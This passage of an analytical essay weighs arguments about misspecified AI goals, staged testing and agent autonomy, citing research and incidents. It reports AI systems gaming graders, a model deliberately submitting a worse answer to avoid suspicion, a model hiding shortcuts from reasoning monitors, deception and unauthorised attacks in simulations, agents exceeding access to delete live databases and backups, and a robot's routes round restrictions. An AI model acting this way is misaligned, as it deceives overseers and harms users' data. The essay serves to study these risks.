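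Finally, few current systems maximise a fixed score in the way the theorem requires. Marklund and colleagues apply their results to any objective that modern industrial methods produce, but they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It is an open question whether it might still behave as though it were. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) defined a "strategic" alignment problem and proved that most learning algorithms then in practical use did not have it. That result is less reassuring about agents that plan and act over many steps, which were much rarer in 2020.

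### Less capability or less access?

If nobody can supply enough information, people can still use a less capable agent. Marklund and colleagues prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that starts from ignorant behaviour and moves away from it under an adjustable pressure, λ. The agent multiplies each plan's original probability by *e* raised to the power λ × score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With λ at zero it behaves ignorantly, and as λ grows it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring plan every time.

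Suppose an ignorant agent would choose a harmless but fairly useless plan 90 per cent of the time, a helpful plan 9.99 per cent of the time and a disastrous plan 0.01 per cent of the time. Under the faulty goal, these plans score 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0.5, 1 and −1.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.72 |
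| 4 | 4.5% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 28% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 96% | −0.91 |

A moderately capable agent does better than one that behaves ignorantly and much better than one that nearly always maximises its score. But at the setting with the best average, the agent still chooses the disastrous plan about one time in 22. If that plan would cause a catastrophe, most people would prefer a λ of 2, despite its lower average, and even that may be too risky.

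Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some goal, pursued with some amount of pressure, beats ignorant behaviour on average. This holds however little information the designer supplies, as long as some ignorant plans are better than others. The law doesn't show how to find that goal or amount of pressure, and the improvement might be tiny. Developers already limit pressure in a similar way when they keep a language model close to its original version while training it with rewards, or stop the training early. A quantilizer also stays close to ordinary plans.

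Limiting access can do better than this. If the disastrous plan needs a permission that the helpful plan doesn't, the owner can withhold it. Even a perfect maximiser then chooses the helpful plan, for a value of 1, which no setting of λ in the table achieves. But if both plans need the same permission, withholding it leaves only the useless plan, worth 0.5, and the moderately capable agent is better on average. The energy company could let its coding agent propose new safety thresholds but not apply them, and deny it access to the simulator. Those restrictions take little effort, but somebody has to recognise that the thresholds and the simulator need protecting.

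Very narrow access protects against catastrophe even if nobody foresees the danger. A planner that can only fill in rosters cannot rearrange the world, whatever its goal, so pursuing an ignorant goal would be little worse than behaving ignorantly. This makes a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense almost impossible, but a system with such narrow access could also do little towards curing cancer.

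An owner who judges an agent by its score has little reason to limit its access. Sienicki and Sienicki show that giving an agent more options can never lower the best score available to it, as long as the old options remain and adding the new ones carries no penalty. The true result may get worse while the score rises, as happened with the website.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a restriction covers only some routes to harm. An agent with read-only access to a database can't corrupt the records directly, but it can still affect them if people act on its output or if it passes that output to a system with wider permissions. This matters more as the agent becomes more capable, because it gets better at finding the remaining routes. Limits on capability have less of this weakness, because they make the agent worse at finding any unusual plan.

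### Could a model settle the question?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a stronger claim, that virtually any goal would cause human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test the usual argument for this claim, and they take no position on whether the claim is true. They also stress that it isn't a forecast, because it concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice.

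That argument has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, an agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. Fourth, restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent, because there are so many ways around them in the real world.

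The last step directly challenges the power objection. To illustrate this, Kovarik and colleagues imagine people who draw a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could promise somebody a share of its future power in return for help. It could build a second robot, or copy its software to a nearby computer. It could rub out the chalk, or damage its own cameras so that it no longer sees the line. It could also use some trick its designers didn't know was possible.

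Each step tells us something that a useful model must contain. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to an argument over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that, however precise it is. In the same way, a model that tests the extinction argument must meet four conditions:

- Human concerns such as happiness or harm can't be basic ingredients of the model. An agent with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" tells us nothing about how hard it is to define either.
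- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- At least one way round restrictions must exist, such as other agents to influence, the ability to make copies, restraints that are themselves part of the world, or possibilities the designer didn't know about.

The models of the past six years don't meet all of these conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat each thing people value as a basic number. Pan and colleagues' simulated car can't dig up the motorway or bribe another driver. The outcomes in Marklund and colleagues' model could stand for anything, including extinction, but the model contains no people, resources or locks. Its assumptions about attainability and independence stand in for how hard it is to reach or describe a safe outcome. These models can still show that a certain kind of mistake gets worse with capability,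 but not that it ends in extinction.

A model that meets the conditions would probably be very complicated. Kovarik and colleagues note that a rigorous proof also needs a model simple enough for experts to work out the agent's best strategy, and the real world is far more complicated than that. Testing the claim directly by experiment might require building AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous. They therefore suggest that the danger could be real and still be "invisible" to current scientific methods. They leave open the more practical approach of dividing the question into smaller ones and studying each in a model that people can solve.

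## Would the fault show in smaller tests first? The argument of 2025

Kovarik and colleagues feared that nobody could test the extinction argument directly without building a dangerous system. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that businesses already routinely run a safer kind of test. They try a new system on something minor and extend its responsibilities only if it does well, so a system with a badly wrong goal would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. This is probably the strongest modern form of the power objection, because it explains why people would withhold power from a faulty system even if they hadn't foreseen the fault.

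### The robot sent for paperclips

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with the example of a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible." A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down immediately and its makers would have to redesign it, so it would never be given control of a factory, let alone the world's resources. They say this early filtering is a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

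If the owner of the parcel depot had tried the uncapped planner on two drivers for a week, the 14-hour shifts would have appeared on the first morning, even if nobody had thought of tiredness beforehand. Marklund and colleagues worry that a designer can't list every possible failure in advance, but a trial can reveal failures that nobody listed.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain more power. Then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their opponents doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means ensuring that a powerful system doesn't act against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

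Most of the defences they favour are therefore "downstream" of the model, where its actions take effect. Their main example is criminals using AI to write fraudulent emails. A model can't distinguish marketing from fraud when someone simply asks for a persuasive email, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever wrote the message. They expect such defences to help against a misaligned system too. A bank's rule that large transfers need two signatures applies whether the request came from a thief or from an AI agent with a strange goal.

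They also consider the more sophisticated worry that a system might behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it, advances in AI also make it easier to detect, and defenders can examine the system's internals.

### A risk that might be zero

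Of all the risks they discuss, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most *speculative*. By this they mean that its true size might be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the true chance was either 0 or 100 per cent, and further measurements could settle which. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly expressing uncertainty about how events will unfold, and more observation wouldn't remove much of it.

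This affects policy because precautions against one danger can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a more serious concern if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty and make society better able to cope with surprises, and they reject attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading.

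In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, rejects six of the essay's claims. One is that people can set some risks aside as speculative and give them low priority, and another is that control is enough without alignment. The group rejects both because it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present judgments about what it can't do will no longer matter.

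The asteroid example weakens the case for giving speculative risks low priority. If deflecting the asteroid would take five years, people might have to start before the measurements were finished. A 2 per cent chance of disaster also justifies the same spending whichever kind of uncertainty it expresses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that precautions could do a lot of harm if the danger turned out not to exist. But that is an argument against drastic restrictions, and hardly at all against modest precautions such as more testing.

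Misalignment also differs from an asteroid strike in that its likelihood depends on what people do. Researchers can't measure once and for all whether advanced AI will be misaligned, because developers keep changing how they train it. A reassuring result for this year's models might not hold for next year's.

### Which faults a trial can find

Suppose that 80 per cent of the systems a company might buy are sound, 10 per cent take instructions too literally, and 10 per cent have a fault that never appears in small jobs. An over-literal system misbehaves in one small job in ten. After 50 small jobs, only about 0.5 per cent of the over-literal systems will still have a clean record. Of all the systems with a clean record, about 89 per cent are sound, 11 per cent have the hidden fault, and fewer than one in a thousand are over-literal.

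So the trial removes almost every system like the robot that steals paperclips. It doesn't remove those with hidden faults, and another thousand small jobs wouldn't either. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the clumsy machine in the usual paperclip story. The remaining question is how many systems have hidden faults, since I made up the 10 per cent figure for the calculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay gives a good example of a hidden fault in a program, sold by the company Epic, that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. The program seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis. This helped the program identify sepsis cases in old records, but on a ward the information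 came too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly. It also shows that a system can pass a test by relying on information that won't be available in time when the system is used.

In a similar fault, called *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and diverges from it afterwards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Both goals produce the same behaviour on every such level, so no number of perfect runs could distinguish them. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. It had learned the wrong goal even though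 they had rewarded the right thing. One such trial was enough to expose the fault, but somebody had to think of trying it.

A more capable system might also tell a small job from an important one. It may then behave well while it has little chance of getting away with misconduct, and misbehave once that chance improves. Staged testing tries systems out where that chance is low, then gives more access to the ones that behaved well.

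Safeguards that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported about its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer watching for implausibly good results would catch a cruder cheat but not this one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones, but those overseers would face the same difficulty. This is a practical reason to doubt that control is enough without alignment. Still, Anthropic did discover the cheating, and several independent safeguards are more likely to catch a system than one is.

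The staged argument also assumes that a bad failure stops a system's progress. AI Futures Project cites Grok, the AI built into the social network X, as a counterexample. After an untested update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The shutdown was about as quick as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it did little to reduce people's trust in Grok.

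### Pleasing the grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for a hidden fault of this kind. In much of a modern model's training, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers, and the training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically and both pass.

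To test whether a model served its users or its grader, the researchers changed what it believed each of them wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies programming tasks. A model that serves users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, and one that serves the grader should follow the grader's. The documents described only what users and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so neither copy could choose a style by imitating a model it had read about.

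Telling the model what the grader preferred would have been easier but less reliable. When the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a case where the grader and users preferred different code, it treated the choice as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

They first tried the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run for capability that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies more strongly favoured the grader over the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.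 This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. The models' preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded that the model finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

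| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

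The right-hand column shows how a test could mislead a developer. If both copies believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the later one would break fewer promises, and the developer might conclude that training had made the model more honest. In fact, the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. Such a system could pass each stage of Narayanan and Kapoor's process only because each stage had a grader.

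These were unfinished copies of a model that is now old, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They also count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader, so a model that tries to please its grader might keep behaving well under competent monitoring. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on watching systems after release. Such a model might still misbehave where nobody was watching, or where the monitor could see only whether the work looked right.

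The study found the fault that ordinary tests would miss, but this required saved copies of the model and permission to retrain them, which a company trying out an AI system on small jobs wouldn't have.

Researchers can also look inside a model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

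### A penalty in the wrong place

An easier way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but a training mistake could spoil this method. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

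Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Language associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in its solutions.

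If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the misplaced penalty is the likely cause.

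In this case, a common safeguard would have missed a growing fault, and capable engineers had weakened that safeguard by mistake. That counts against the carelessness objection. In the engineers' favour, the run was small and Google didn't use it in any product. Google also found the problem, published it and gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

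The result also raises a problem for the example of the robot sent for paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its makers to redesign it after it steals, and assume that the redesign removes the fault. Redesigning a trained system often means training it further against the behaviour that people noticed. That might teach the robot not to steal, or only not to steal where anyone can see, and it would pass the next trial in either case.

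### The model OpenAI held back

The best recent evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to its authorised task and how it reported what it had done.

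In this case OpenAI found a fault in testing and scrapped the model before release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI did so just before its annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is evidence against the view that competition always defeats caution. But OpenAI found the fault with tests it had designed to look for deception and overreach. A customer trying the model on small jobs might have missed it, since the customer would have relied partly on the model's own reports of its work.

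Jackson objects that a private company with strong financial reasons to release its best model shouldn't be the one to decide. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model while working on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. People outside the company mostly have to trust that it fixed the problem and didn't just train away the signs of it.

An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market. The day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Jackson describes the model creating fake identities to deceive software developers, using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and inserting malicious code into publicly shared software.

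The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved better with real targets. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests, was still concerned, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real. The test found a fault, but the institute published the result only after customers had the model.

A model can also do harm before its company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe organisations that adopt AI cautiously, but the first organisation to use a new model is usually the one that built it. AI Futures Project lists AI companies among the most important adopters and sees little to stop them from using their latest models quickly. Jackson accuses OpenAI of repeatedly failing to secure its models internally, which led to incidents in which its agents targeted outside organisations. In one,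 they accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Those systems had gained consequential access without first proving reliable in a series of smaller jobs.

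## 2025 to 2026: how much control people have given AI agents

According to the power objection, people will keep important access away from an AI system until they have good reason to trust it. For decades nobody could test this prediction properly, because no system was capable enough to be worth giving that access. Since 2025, companies have sold agents that edit files, run commands and send messages, and some have measured how closely their customers supervise the agents.

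### Two forecasts

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime or which child is at risk of mistreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. They expected other work to change slowly too, just as factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the whole production line.

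The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may still lack a good program for predicting sepsis, but 76 per cent of doctors in a study the group cites used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a hospital has to buy the sepsis program, connect it to patient records and train the staff.

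They also disagree about how to measure adoption. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor guide to importance. It mentions the suspicion, which the government denied, that a chatbot suggested the formula for the US tariffs of 2025. That would have taken a single session. A doctor or official who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so these examples are better evidence that people take advice from AI than that they delegate decisions to it.

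Which forecast matters more depends on who would be harmed. A hospital that refuses an unsafe program protects its own patients, but one laboratory's caution does little to protect people from an agent that a careless laboratory releases.

### A million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is probably the most detailed public study of how much people let agents do. It draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, and on a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers couldn't link those single actions into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records rather than read them themselves.

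The main changes were in Claude Code. A "turn" here is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

| | New users, or earlier | Experienced users, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts with no approvals at all | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
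| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's researchers think the first row reflects a change in how people supervise the agent rather than growing carelessness. A beginner who approves each step can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. Staff seem to have had good reason to intervene less, because the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

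But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. Many of their interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help. An interruption also prevents damage only if the damage happens slowly enough for the user to see it coming, which was Wiener's worry about speed.

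The comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Such enthusiasts may have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case the figures partly reflect who kept using it rather than how experience changed their trust. They were also mostly writing software, which users can test by running it, while a lawyer or doctor can't check an agent's work so easily.

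Long runs are rare, and the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The researchers infer that people were gradually trusting the agent with more ambitious work, and that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. This supports the objection that people wouldn't give a dangerous system power, because it means they were holding back. It is less reassuring if they were holding back mainly because the agent was new to them, since that reason disappears with practice.

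The agent also limited itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

Of the million actions by customers' agents, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Most of those were probably harmless, since the researchers' example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

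However, an agent takes many actions. If each had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55 per cent of the time. Real irreversible actions are less evenly spread. A programming agent might go for days without taking one, while an agent that answers customers takes one with every reply.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. They took some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The true figures may be lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement in the records where there was none. But some customers may have checked the results later, without Anthropic being able to see it.

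The researchers also had Claude rate each action's risk and independence from 1 to 10. They averaged the scores within groups of similar actions and found few groups that scored high on both, which is roughly what the power objection predicts. One of the exceptions involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, which was probably a security test. Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for independence but only 2.2 for risk. That risk score seems low, since Claude was judging one trade at a time and a trading program can lose a lot of money through many small trades. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also left out any group with too few actions or customers, so a rare but very dangerous use wouldn't appear in the results.

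### Who decides how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from a user led to about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

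This division of labour seems sensible, and most people deal with a builder or an accountant the same way. It also led to the 14-hour shifts at the parcel depot, where the owner chose the goal and left the method to the planner.

People who knew more about the subject delegated more, the opposite of what we would expect if people delegated mostly out of ignorance. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. The agents' work also moved closer to systems that other people depend on. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and running programs, rose from 14 to 21 per cent over the seven months. The study left out agents that run with no person in the conversation, which account for a substantial share of use and are presumably the least supervised.

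Data from other companies show a similar pattern. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that the longest 0.1 per cent of agent runs lasted more than an hour, and that people supervised more than 80 per cent of long turns only lightly. Cursor, which makes a popular programming agent, offers a mode in which a second AI system, rather than the user, reviews doubtful actions. The second system blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and only about 7 per cent of conversations in this mode interrupt the user even once. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the second system misses.

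### Higher stakes

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast quite well. However, counting every edit as an action exaggerates the gap, because a programming agent may edit files hundreds of times to finish one job.

Governments use AI widely, but there is little public evidence of how much control they and their armed forces have given it. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but frequent use can involve little delegation, as when an official drafts letters with a chatbot. The group also reports that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. It infers that the military plans to use AI for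 something, but says it doesn't know the details.

Much more is known about the AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

By then OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rightly warns that this measures running time, not discoveries. At that ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day supervising agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

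The agents' abilities are uneven, which gives people a practical reason to stay involved. OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Google DeepMind's position in October was similar. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. "Steering" could mean anything from designing the change to correcting one line, so the figure is better evidence of how often people take part than of how much they control. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*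 (2026) reports that a month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called the use of AI to design, train and debug its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities.

Anthropic's engineers now direct and review more code than they type. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 they contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The increase can still make the code harder to check. An engineer with an hour to review 400 lines can spend nine seconds on each. With 3,200 lines, that falls to about one second, unless the company finds more reviewers or lets AI do the reviewing.

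The evidence from the laboratories therefore supports both forecasts. People there still make the largest decisions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But they have also quickly adopted agents for work that shapes the next generation of AI, as the AI Futures Project expected.

### Agents that deleted things

An agent with real access can do damage because its goal leaves something out, because it makes an ordinary mistake, or because an outsider takes control of it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Only the first kind of damage bears directly on the argument about misspecified objectives, but the other two still show what access people were willing to give.

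In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that an AI agent from Replit had deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies from a live database. He was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it could still alter the database. The agent also wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction left out nothing important, but the agent broke it. The rule existed only in the conversation, when it could have been enforced by restricting the agent's access to the database.

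In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was reading, used the key to reach the company's live database, and deleted the database and the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent then apologised.

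Nobody had decided to let this agent delete the company's data, but somebody had left a key where the agent could read it, and the key allowed deletion. People who object that nobody would give an AI system dangerous power tend to overlook that a system can gain access nobody meant it to have, as happened here on a small scale. The agent needed only a task and no reason to leave the key alone, not a wish for power. It is hard to see how destroying the database helped with the task, however, so an ordinary mistake probably played at least as large a part as a faulty goal.

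In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test version and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026). Human engineers also make this kind of mistake. The developer had given the agent unlimited rights, so nothing stopped it from destroying the live data.

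In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work disappeared. The cause is less clear. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have deleted too much while clearing space.

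These agents often acted too fast for anyone to stop them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports another incident, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 460 a second. An experienced user who is ready to interrupt gives little protection at that speed.

Individual stories don't show which cause is most common. Google DeepMind has better evidence from its analysis of a million tasks by coding agents. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), most of the incidents DeepMind flagged came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, rather than deliberately working against the company. Pursuing a goal too aggressively is very close to what Russell and Bostrom described, but the company's summary combines it with misunderstanding. *Agent-Inflicted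 Damage*, by Cyera, which sells protection against such harm, lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. Without the number of agents at work, it is hard to judge from this count how common such accidents are.

On the whole, the incidents count against the belief that people won't give an unreliable system power over things they value. People did so repeatedly, sometimes by choice and sometimes by leaving an access key where an agent could use it. However, the losses were local and the deletions themselves weren't hidden, which supports the power objection. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people learn from such failures. Replit did, but 15 months later other people were still giving agents access to their only good copy of something.

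### What the limits cost

Engineers have long known the main remedy, *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent editing a website, for example, couldn't delete the customer records. This would have prevented or reduced the damage in each of these cases, whatever the cause, without anyone having to predict the mistake.

Restricting an agent takes work, because somebody has to decide what access each task requires and keep those decisions up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in a closed environment as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs its own configuration. Restricted agents also stop more often. In Anthropic's February study, 12 per cent of the times Claude Code stopped itself, it was to ask for missing passwords or access. Each request delayed the user, but the PocketOS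 agent should have stopped to ask when it found the key.

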